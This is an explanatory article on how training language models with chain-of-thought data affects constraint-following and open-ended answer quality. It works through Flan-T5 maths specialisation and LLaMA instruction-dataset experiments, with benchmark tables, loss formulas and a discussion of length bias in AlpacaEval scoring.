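# Side effects of chain-of-thought training data on instruction-following in language models

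## Chain-of-thought training data and the two kinds of loss

Chain-of-thought training data is text that teaches a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The name comes from prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought (CoT) as the intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that lead to a model's final output. They got models to produce these steps by putting a few worked examples, usually eight, before each question, without changing the models. Developers later moved the worked examples from the prompt into training, a change that Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*.

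Training on chain-of-thought data raises scores on maths and other reasoning tests. It can also make a model worse at tasks that have little to do with maths, such as keeping to a word limit, answering an everyday request well or refusing a harmful one. How large this damage looks depends a lot on the baseline.

### From base model to instruction-tuned model

A language model is first pretrained on a very large amount of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text but has not learned to answer requests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model given a quiz question may well produce another quiz question, because quiz questions in its training text mostly come in lists.

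*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "instruction tuning" for further training that makes a pretrained model better at responding to the wide range of requests people make in plain language. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect pairs of requests and good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. Many then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred. The resulting model is called an instruction-tuned model.

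SFT works by lowering a number called the training loss. For a request *x* and a target output *y*, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the target, and π is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to the next target token given the request and the target so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training changes the model most where it assigns the target tokens low probability.

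The loss is a sum over output tokens only. Wang and colleagues mark where the user's part of a conversation ends and the model's part begins, and they exclude the user's tokens from the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) calls this the conventional choice but questions whether it is the best one. The model therefore receives the request as input but is not trained to write requests. Every output token has equal weight, whether it is part of the answer the user wanted or part of a phrase that happens to be next to it.

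### One question, two training examples

For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected thousands of grade-school maths questions. One of them, slightly reworded, can serve as two different training examples.

| | Request | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? | 6 |
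| Answer with steps | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? | Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. A dozen is 12, so Beth has 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. Among 16 people, that is 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. The answer is 6. |

The target with steps is CoT data because the output contains the reasoning as well as the answer. Yu and colleagues write such a target as *y* = [*r*; *a*], where *r* is the reasoning and *a* is the answer. The steps are included to teach arithmetic, but the model also learns other things from them. It learns to produce long outputs, since this target has several dozen tokens and the other has one. It learns a layout, with an equation in each sentence and a fixed closing phrase. It also learns to explain when the user asked only for a number.

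Under the formula, the "6" makes up nearly the whole loss in the answer-only example. In the example with steps, the final "6" is one term among dozens, and most of the others concern wording and intermediate results. Developers also commonly end each target with a marker that stops generation, and the model learns to predict that marker too. The answer-only example therefore trains the model to stop after a single number, while the example with steps trains it to continue until the explanation is complete.

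Cobbe and colleagues told the people who wrote their problems to explain their work as much as possible, though each could use their own style. Explaining is a sensible habit for a maths tutor, but it becomes a problem when a user makes a request such as "Reply with one word". Nothing in the two examples limits explanation to maths, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model learns that limit.

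CoT outputs are not always long, however. In the collection that Wang and colleagues assembled, the CoT dataset consists of older language-processing tasks with reasoning written by people. Its outputs are on average less than a sixth as long as those in ShareGPT, a set of conversations between users and chatbots. Training on such data teaches models to respond more briefly than training on ordinary chat does.

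### Short solutions, long reasoning and where both come from

The solution to Beth's problem is short and direct. Since about 2024, reasoning models have instead written long CoT, which can run to thousands of tokens and includes false starts, checks and changes of plan. A long CoT for Beth's problem might first treat "two dozen" as the total, correct this to two dozen per batch, start again, reach 6, and then confirm the result by dividing 8 dozen cookies among 16 people, which gives half a dozen each.

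*Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes short CoT from long CoT. In a short CoT, the number of steps stays below a small bound, each step leads only to the next, and no step occurs twice. Long CoT has a far higher bound, and it allows several branches from one step and returns to earlier steps to correct them.

Long CoT data usually has a distinct layout. In the training set used in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each target starts with a thinking section between two markers, followed by a tidy step-by-step solution and the answer. The markers let software separate the thinking from the text meant for the user. Some models also have a thinking mode that the user can switch off. When it is on, the model writes a thinking section before it answers.

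Cobbe and colleagues used solutions written by people. Few people would write out thousands of tokens of false starts, so most long CoT data comes from other models. Distillation is SFT on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. For example, Ren and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer about 20,000 maths questions several times each with thinking switched on, and kept only responses whose final answer was correct. The remaining responses still have the teacher's phrasing, typical length and formatting, which the student model learns to reproduce token by token.

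Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model no text to copy. The model writes its own attempts, and a program rewards the good ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a version in which the model makes 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earns a reward for a correct final answer, and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

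$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, and the others earn nothing, ignoring the format reward. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward for correctness does not depend on how the model phrased its reasoning or on whether it would have kept to a word limit.

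Developers often use both RL and distillation within one family of models. DeepSeek-AI, for example, trained a large model mainly with RL and then distilled its reasoning into several smaller ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) uses the same set of maths problems both for RL and for SFT on answers that another model wrote, so the two differ in the training method and in which model wrote the text.

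### Two meanings of instruction-following

Researchers use "instruction-following" for two abilities. One is constraint-following, which means obeying explicit, checkable requirements, such as those in "Describe the water cycle in at most 50 words and use no commas". A short program can count the words and look for commas, without anyone judging the quality of the description.

The other is open-ended answer quality, meaning how highly judges rate a model's answers to ordinary requests. A request like "Help me write to my landlord about a broken heater" has no single right answer and sets no checkable limit, so a person or another model has to read the letter and judge it.

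A model can do well at one of these and badly at the other. A dull, vague description of the water cycle passes the constraint check if it has 45 words and no commas, while a clear description of 60 words fails. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues use "open-ended instruction following" for what judges measure, while the best-known test with "instruction-following" in its title measures only constraint-following. Ren and colleagues report the two separately. A claim that CoT data harms instruction-following is hard to assess without knowing which one it refers to.

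### The tests that recur

Three of the common tests are sets of maths problems. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. About 1,000 of them form the test, and the rest, with their worked solutions, often serve as CoT data.

MATH500 is harder. It contains 500 competition problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) chose in *Let's Verify Step by Step* to represent a larger test called MATH. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

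The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, run by the Mathematical Association of America. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes automatic marking easy. The association holds two versions a year. Even a benchmark that uses both has only 30 questions, so a single question changes the score by more than three percentage points.

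BIG-Bench Hard covers reasoning more broadly. Its 23 tasks include working out whether "(not True) or False" is true, closing a sequence of brackets correctly, and answering questions about causes or humour. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) notes that simple rules are enough to mark the answers, but that eight of the tasks offer only two options, so guessing gets about half of those answers right. The strongest models had passed 90% by early 2025, but the test still distinguishes between the small and older models used in much of the research on side effects.

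*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which measures how well models follow constraints. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more requirements, drawn from 25 kinds, such as a minimum number of sentences, a forbidden word, an answer entirely in lowercase or a set closing phrase. A program checks each requirement.

AlpacaEval measures open-ended answer quality on 805 requests. A judge model compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's, and the score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. A model compared with itself scores 50%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. The baseline and the judge have changed over the years, so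 win rates from 2023 and 2025 may not be comparable.

### Loss against the start and loss against an alternative

"Loss" has two meanings here. Training loss is the number that SFT lowers. A loss on a test is a score lower than some comparison score, so whether there is a loss, and how large it is, depends on the comparison chosen.

Loss against the start means that a model scores lower after the training than the same model did before it. Loss against an alternative means that it scores lower than the same model reaches when developers train it on comparable data without CoT. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100 on a test of constraint-following:

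| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before the training | 40 |
| After training on 10,000 maths questions with worked steps | 46 |
| After training on the same 10,000 questions with answers only | 55 |

The CoT-trained model scores 6 points higher than the starting model but 9 points lower than the model trained on answers alone. The 15-point difference between these two results is the gain from training on answers alone, which does not depend on the worked steps. One comparison shows a gain and the other a loss whenever the CoT-trained model's score lies between the other two.

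The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model's instruction-following score falls from 80 to 70 after training on maths questions with worked steps, but from 80 to 62 after training on the same questions with answers only. Training with the steps lowered the score by 10 points, yet it did less harm than training without them. It would be wrong to blame the reasoning for the fall, because training on such a narrow set of questions did damage in either form.

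Many disputes about CoT data depend on which comparison is used. From the scores in the table, one group could correctly report that CoT data improves instruction-following and another that it harms it. A developer deciding whether to train a model further needs the comparison with the start. A researcher who wants to know what the reasoning itself does needs the comparison with the alternative, because only that comparison cancels out the other effects of the training.

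The start is not always easy to define. A base model has barely learned to answer requests, so almost any set of requests and responses may raise its score, whereas an instruction-tuned model has more ability to lose. Wang and colleagues did not run their untrained base models on AlpacaEval because those models had little ability to follow instructions, and without a starting score, loss against the start cannot be computed. Recent instruction-tuned models may also already have been trained on CoT data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the training of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers ran SFT on reasoning first and only then split the model into a reasoning version and an ordinary instruction-following one.

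"Comparable data" can also mean either the same questions with bare answers or an equal number of everyday requests. A long CoT example may contain a hundred times as many tokens as a bare answer, so two datasets with equal numbers of examples can involve very different amounts of training. Ren and colleagues trained base models on long CoT data and on the same data with the thinking sections removed, which allows both comparisons. Their "no-CoT" targets still contain a step-by-step solution, so the experiment compares long CoT with short worked solutions rather than bare answers.

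## Flan-T5 trained on worked maths solutions (2023)

In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model on worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. The model improved at maths, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 41.8% to 0.0%.

At the time of the experiment, many researchers believed that CoT worked only in models with more than 100 billion parameters, because smaller ones gained almost nothing from CoT prompts. Fu and colleagues wanted to know whether a small model could learn to reason about maths if its other abilities were allowed to decline. They expected this decline and set out to measure it.

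### Design

Fu and colleagues trained Flan-T5, Google's instruction-tuned version of T5, at 250 million, 760 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The teacher was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model they presumed to have at least 175 billion parameters. It wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training questions. They kept only those with the right final answer, which left about 130,000 short CoT solutions, or roughly 19 per question.

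The students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. At each position the training compared the student's distribution over possible next tokens with the teacher's, which amounts to lowering

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *q* is the teacher's probability for token *v* at position *t*. When *q* puts all its weight on one token, this is the ordinary SFT loss. OpenAI's interface revealed only the five most likely tokens, so Fu and colleagues set the rest to zero. This method lowered the training loss faster than ordinary SFT did, but accuracy came out about the same.

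Besides GSM8K, the maths tests were MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP, three sets of primary-school word problems. Fu and colleagues used validation questions from these three sets to choose which saved version of each model to keep. They did not use BIG-Bench Hard, their measure of general ability, to make that choice. They ran BIG-Bench Hard once with CoT prompting and once with prompts that asked for the answer only.

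### Gains and losses

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest and smallest models.

| Test | 11B before | 11B after | 250M before | 250M after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.1 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| MultiArith | 51.7 | 63.0 | 7.0 | 29.7 |
| ASDiv | 36.5 | 37.6 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| SVAMP | 39.7 | 35.6 | 3.8 | 14.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | 47.4 | 19.6 | 24.2 | 3.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, CoT | 41.8 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.1 |

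The gain varied even within maths. The 250M model improved on all four test sets, by 15 points on average. The 11B model improved by about 5 points on average, but it barely changed on ASDiv and lost 4.1 points on SVAMP. That drop is about 20 questions out of 500, so it may be chance, but the 11B model clearly did not make the large gain on SVAMP that the smaller models did.

All of these losses are measured against Flan-T5 before the maths training. Fu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same questions with answers alone, and their training mixture contained answer-only examples alongside the worked solutions. The results therefore show how narrow maths training affected Flan-T5, but not how much of the loss came from the reasoning text.

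BIG-Bench Hard requires a model to answer in the form the prompt asks for, though it is also not a test of instruction-following as such. The format requirement matters a great deal here.

### Four data formats

Fu and colleagues wrote their training data in four formats. The input is either the question alone ("zero-shot") or four solved examples followed by the question ("in-context"), and the target output for each is either the answer alone or the reasoning and the answer.

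| | Question only | Four solved examples, then the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | zero-shot answer-only | in-context answer-only |
| **Reasoning and answer** | zero-shot CoT | in-context CoT |

To test the effect of input format, the researchers trained one version of the 3B model only on in-context data and another only on zero-shot data. They tested both on GSM8K questions with and without solved examples in the prompt. The version trained on in-context data improved in both settings, although it had never trained on a question without examples. The version trained on zero-shot data improved on questions without examples but gradually lost its ability to answer when solved examples came first.

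Both tests used the same kind of maths problem, but the second model's GSM8K score rose with one prompt layout while it fell with another. A falling score can therefore reflect an unfamiliar prompt, even when the model can still solve the problem.

Fu and colleagues recommend mixing the formats, as they did for their main models. *The Flan Collection* (2023), a study of instruction-tuning data, supports this advice on a much wider set of tasks. Training on a mixture of zero-shot, in-context and CoT prompts improved results in all three settings, and adding just 10% in-context prompts raised zero-shot results by at least 2%.

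### The order of events

Fu and colleagues saved and tested a checkpoint of the model after every 10,000 training examples. The 3B model's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard with CoT was already zero at the first checkpoint, less than a tenth of the way through one pass over the data, and it did not recover at later ones.

Much of the decline in answer-only accuracy came early, although the paper describes it as gradual. Accuracy fell from roughly 30% to roughly 10% by the start of the curve and then drifted lower. Maths accuracy rose much more slowly. The 3B model needed about 90,000 examples to level off, and the 250M model was still improving in its third pass over the 130,000 examples.

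### The capacity explanation

Fu and colleagues attribute the results to model capacity. They argue that a model of more than 100 billion parameters has enough capacity to do well on many tasks, while a model of 10 billion or fewer has only a limited amount. In their account, instruction tuning spreads a small model's capacity across many tasks, and training on maths alone concentrates it there, which lowers general ability.

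The specialised 11B Flan-T5 averaged 40.8% on the four maths sets, ahead of the 35.9% scored by LaMDA, a general Google model with 137 billion parameters. PaLM, another Google model, did well on both maths and BIG-Bench Hard with 60 billion parameters. The 11B model also kept 41% of its answer-only score on BIG-Bench Hard, a larger share than any smaller model.

The experiment gives limited support for the idea that small models lose general ability because they lack capacity. Fu and colleagues did not give LaMDA or PaLM the same maths training, so we can't tell whether a large model would have kept its general ability. (Larger models trained on long CoT came later.) Among the small models, the 760M version kept 21% of its answer-only score and the 3B version only 8%, the opposite of what we would expect if size protected general ability. With CoT prompting, scores at all four sizes fell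 to between 0.0 and 0.3, although the largest model has 44 times as many parameters as the smallest. If maths were taking capacity from other tasks, the losses should also roughly keep pace with the maths gains, but the CoT score had vanished before most of the maths learning took place.

CoT training does not in itself destroy general reasoning in Flan-T5 models of this size. In *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) trained the same 3B and 11B models on 1.84 million examples with reasoning, drawn from 1,060 tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard with CoT, the 3B model rose from 34.1 to 38.4 and the 11B model from 38.6 to 42.2. Because Kim and colleagues were not trying to build a maths specialist, their result leaves open whether one small model can do well at both maths and general reasoning.

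### What a score of zero means

A score of exactly zero is odd, because a model that guessed on the eight two-option tasks in BIG-Bench Hard and failed everything else would average about 17%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists the sizes of five two-option tasks, which total 1,187 questions. A model that guessed in the right format would have essentially no chance of getting them all wrong.

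A model that had only become bad at reasoning should therefore score near the guessing level. A score of 0.0 suggests that the marking program found almost no usable answers. The 3B model's answer-only score of 3.2 is also far below guessing, so the same problem probably affected both kinds of prompt.

Marking programs can easily miss correct answers. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) describes a widely used program for BIG-Bench Hard that searches the output for "So the answer is" and takes whatever follows. Some models gave the correct option without writing those words and got no credit until the researchers changed the rule. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem on multiple-choice tasks by letting the model write its reasoning, adding a fixed phrase to introduce the answer, and taking the option to which the model then assigned the highest probability. They scored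 the other tasks by exact matching. Under this scoring, even a 3B T5 model without instruction tuning got about 27%.

Fu and colleagues do not show what their models wrote on BIG-Bench Hard. Their published code, *Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning from code-davinci-002 to FlanT5*, has notebooks for prompting Flan-T5 on the four maths sets but none for BIG-Bench Hard. A plausible guess is that the models answered questions about sarcasm or word order with a calculation and a number, since every solved example in their training had ended that way. The paper has no evidence to confirm or rule this out.

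Experiments on related models make the format explanation credible. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, trained mT5, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual relative of T5, to output only "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False", and its trivia score fell from 17.6 to 0.2. Its translation and summarisation scores fell to zero. On two other tasks with true-or-false answers, its scores held steady or rose.

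To test whether the model had lost these skills or only the ability to express them, the researchers split the training into two stages. They first froze the model and trained a short sequence of artificial input vectors, which could capture the output format. They then trained the model itself with these vectors attached, and removed the vectors before testing other tasks. The model did slightly better on the trained task than under ordinary training (92.8 against 92.1) and kept its full trivia score of 17.6. An English T5 model of similar size behaved the same way. Limited capacity cannot explain the original collapse, because a model of the same size learned the same task equally well and kept the other skill.

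The separation was less clear when the model was trained to translate into French, after which summarisation stayed poor under either method. None of this training used CoT data, but it shows that narrow training can reduce a model of this size to near-zero performance without reasoning text in the targets.

*ALERT* (2022), a study of reasoning in Meta's OPT models, found a milder form of the same problem. Fine-tuning tied the models to particular answer templates, but the fine-tuned model looked better than the original once the researchers judged the quality of its answers separately from their format. Models were more flexible when their fine-tuning data included reasoning.

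### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The easiest check is to re-score the outputs. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) scored the same GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard outputs by two rules. One accepted only answers in the required format, and the other also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters agreed with 98.1% of the answers credited only by the lenient rule. If the specialised Flan-T5 scored 0 under the strict rule and about 40 under the lenient one, almost all of the loss would be due to format.

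Lenient marking cannot help if the model answers every question with arithmetic, but a brief retraining could show whether it still has the older ability. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used this method on a model that had learned facts about invented people. When they began training it on new people, its accuracy on questions about the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, where accuracy returned to nearly 100%. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them.

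For Flan-T5, the equivalent would be to retrain the specialised model on a few worked examples from some BIG-Bench Hard tasks and test it on the others. A T5 model without instruction tuning should get the same retraining as a control, to show how much a model can learn from those examples alone. If Flan-T5 quickly returned to a score of about 42 and the control did not, that would mean the maths training had hidden the ability without erasing it.

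The answer may differ between the two prompts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also worked with invented biographies. They found that early in training, a shift common to all the old facts made them inaccessible but left them mostly intact. Changes to individual facts then built up slowly and caused lasting loss. If reasoning behaves like factual recall, which is a big assumption, the ability that collapsed instantly with CoT prompting would be mostly hidden, while the slow part of the answer-only decline could be lasting loss.

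Even if the maths training did erode the model's general abilities, that would not prove that limited capacity was the cause, since training can overwrite an ability that the model had room to keep. If limited capacity were the cause, no training could give an 11B Flan-T5 both 27% on GSM8K and 42% on BIG-Bench Hard. Mixing general data into the maths training would test this.

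## LLaMA trained on one instruction dataset at a time (2023)

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues trained twelve copies of one base model, each on a different instruction dataset. The copy trained on CoT data gained 25.5 points on grade-school maths, but its answers to everyday requests on AlpacaEval won 6.0% of comparisons, against 70.5% for the copy trained on ShareGPT's chatbot conversations. Unlike the Flan-T5 experiment, this one included other datasets for comparison, and some of those with almost no reasoning in their answers led to even lower win rates.

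### Datasets and tests

The main model was LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues put every dataset into the same chat format, trained all of the model's parameters for two passes over the data, and ran the same tests on each trained model.

The CoT dataset has 100,000 examples. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Camels in a Changing Climate* that it includes the GSM8K training questions. This gives models trained on it an advantage on the GSM8K test, because they have practiced the same kind of problem. Like CoT, Flan V2 and SuperNI consist of older language-processing tasks, but nearly all their answers are short and contain no reasoning. The remaining datasets contain requests answered by people or by OpenAI's models.

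Wang and colleagues also combined datasets into two mixtures. The human mixture contains CoT, Flan V2, and Dolly and Open Assistant, two sets of requests and answers written by people. The larger Human+GPT mixture adds ShareGPT and two sets of answers from OpenAI models, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca. They named the models trained on this mixture Tülu.

The table gives results for the 13B model. TyDiQA consists of questions about passages in 11 languages. The coding test has 164 Python problems, and the model gets ten attempts at each. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judged the model's answers against those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

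| Training data | Average answer in tokens | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard, CoT | TyDiQA | Coding | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested |
| CoT | 53 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| SuperNI | 39 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | – | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
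| Human+GPT mixture | – | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

### Sorting the losses

Coding is the only test in the table on which training on CoT data lowered the model's score. The drop of 4.9 points equals about eight problems, which could be chance in a single run. But the 7B model dropped by almost the same amount, from 20.5 to 15.7, so some of the loss is probably real. The reasoning steps are unlikely to be the cause, because Flan V2 and SuperNI lowered the coding score much further.

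The maths gain is far too large to be chance, even though Wang and colleagues scored GSM8K on only 200 questions. The TyDiQA gain is less certain, because the 7B model lost about two points on it after the same training. CoT data also reduced toxic output. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text, the 13B model's share of toxic responses fell from 82.6% to 43.9% after training on CoT data, and to 2.5% after training on ShareGPT.

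There is no AlpacaEval score from before training to compare with the 6.0%, so training on the CoT dataset could even have raised the score. The result is 64.5 points lower than with ShareGPT, but ShareGPT is a poor match for the CoT dataset because it has more examples, several turns per conversation, different requests and answers almost seven times as long. Training on ShareGPT also lowered the TyDiQA score by 12.7 points from its level before training.

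### Low scores without reasoning steps

Flan V2 and SuperNI are much closer comparisons for CoT. Each has about 100,000 single-turn examples, with tasks from the same kind of source as the CoT data. Models trained on them won 3.2% and 4.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly less than the CoT-trained model. At 7B, they won 3.1% and 2.9%, against 5.0% for CoT. Compared with these datasets, CoT data shows no loss in open-ended answer quality and gives a much higher maths score.

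Models trained on instruction data converted from older language-processing tasks gave poor open-ended answers with or without reasoning steps in the data, so the 6.0% score can't be explained simply by reasoning steps spoiling an otherwise good dataset. The comparison is not a perfect test of the reasoning steps, which would need the same questions with and without them.

Training on SuperNI also caused a collapse like the one in Flan-T5. The 13B model scored 4.5 on BIG-Bench Hard with CoT prompts, well below chance, and its score when prompted for the answer alone fell from 37.1 to 9.4. The 7B model scored 3.3 with CoT prompts but 37.4 with answer-only prompts, so it could still do many of the tasks. Training on answers without reasoning can therefore ruin performance on prompts that call for reasoning.

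*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments...* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) found the same broad pattern in newer models, in a much larger experiment. The team trained over 1,000 models and reported results mainly for ten base models, each trained separately on ten datasets. Maths data raised maths scores in particular, while Flan data lowered scores on most tests.

### How a model picks up the length of its training answers

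Because the stop marker after each training answer counts towards the loss, the model learns at each position how likely an answer is to end there. If *h* is the probability of stopping at token *t*, the chance that an answer runs past *n* tokens is

$$P(\text{length} > n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t)$$

Suppose, as a simplification, that the stopping probability *h* is the same at every token. The average response length is then 1/*h*, so *h* would be about 1.9% for a model that matches the CoT data's average of 53 tokens and about 0.28% for one that matches ShareGPT's average of 358. The first model would write more than 200 tokens in about 2% of its responses, and the second in about 57%.

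A real model's probability of stopping depends on the request and on what it has already written. A model could in principle learn to answer quiz questions briefly and write longer letters, but it needs examples of both, and a dataset of older language-processing tasks has few requests that call for a long reply.

*InstructReplay* (2026) measured this kind of copying in three instruction-tuned models that already tended to write at length. Before the experiment, their answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens. The researchers then trained them on factual questions with answers of about 30 tokens, and their replies became short. One model answered a request for a letter with a single sentence and also broke the requirement to write in lowercase. Across 60 trained models, those whose replies shrank most tended to lose the most accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the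 idea that the training changed how the models answered more than it changed their knowledge. Tests that did not require a written answer support the same idea, since they showed much less damage.

Copying does not always happen. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), researchers trained Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft, on short answers written by people, and its replies became about 25% longer relative to the target answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They suggest that this training was too light to change how the model answers, or that it disrupted the model's ability to stop. Wang and colleagues changed every parameter of a base model that had no established way of answering, so copying was more likely in their experiment.

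### How much of the AlpacaEval gap is length

Among the 13B models, the AlpacaEval win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues then built a dummy judge that always picked the answer with more distinct tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's but accounted for 91% of the variation in them. They do not believe that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens. The correlation cannot show whether it was, because a good answer to an open-ended request often needs more words, and the datasets with long answers mostly came from stronger models.

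Asking one model for shorter or longer answers is a better test, because the model's ability stays the same. Dubois and colleagues did this with GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline in their version of AlpacaEval. The model's win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise, 50% with the ordinary prompt and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction models the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on request *x* as

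$$q = \text{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{std}(\Delta\text{len})}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms represent the general quality of the two models, Δlen is the difference in answer length, and the last term accounts for the request's difficulty. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. To get the length-controlled score, Dubois and colleagues fit the formula to the judge's decisions, set the length term to zero and average the result over all requests. GPT-4 Turbo's range then narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and the correlation with rankings by human users on the website Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is only partial, since one model's length-controlled score in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved between 23% and 29% when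 the researchers changed the length they asked for.

Wang and colleagues used the older, uncorrected score. A rough calculation suggests that length explains a lot of their gap but probably not all of it. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo for detailed instead of concise answers multiplied its odds of winning by about six, and the odds for the other models in that test changed less. The odds for the ShareGPT-trained model are about 37 times those for the CoT-trained model. However, the two experiments used different baselines, and the prompts may have changed answer length less than the datasets did.

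Results from the other datasets in the 2023 experiment also suggest that length was not the only factor. Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, has the same average answer length as the CoT data, 53 tokens, but the Baize-trained model won 21.9% of comparisons, more than three times as many as the CoT-trained one. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca contain the same 52,000 requests, but Davinci-003 wrote the answers in Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. Using GPT-4's answers raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%. They were two and a half times as long, but they also came from a better model.

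A judge's preference for detail can be justified. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) examined 50 pairs of answers and found 33 in which both answers met the request about equally well. In those pairs, GPT-4 chose the more detailed answer, which the human annotator also found more helpful. But longer answers are not always better. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), a model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers kept improving its win rate after the early stage of training, even as its replies grew shorter.

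### Human ratings

Wang and colleagues asked 18 researchers and students to rate answers to 332 requests. The raters compared Tülu 65B with three other models, none of which was trained on CoT data alone, so the study has no human ratings to check the 6.0% score against.

About 80% of the examples in the human mixture come from CoT and Flan V2, whose answers are short. The 65B model trained on this mixture scored lower on AlpacaEval than the much smaller Tülu 7B (43.4% against 48.6%). Yet the raters judged more of the 65B model's answers acceptable, meaning that they answered the request without significant errors or repetition.

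The AlpacaEval gap may still be real. The two models differ greatly in size, and human ratings mostly agreed with AlpacaEval elsewhere. The raters also found a large benefit from adding answers written by OpenAI's models.

### What the mixtures kept

LLaMA trained on the human mixture scored 38.5 on GSM8K, keeping nearly all of the maths gain from CoT data, and 35.0% on AlpacaEval. LLaMA trained on the Human+GPT mixture scored higher on both, with 40.5 and 56.5%. Its coding score was 35.9, compared with 28.6 before instruction training, so the coding loss disappeared once the training data included code and chat.

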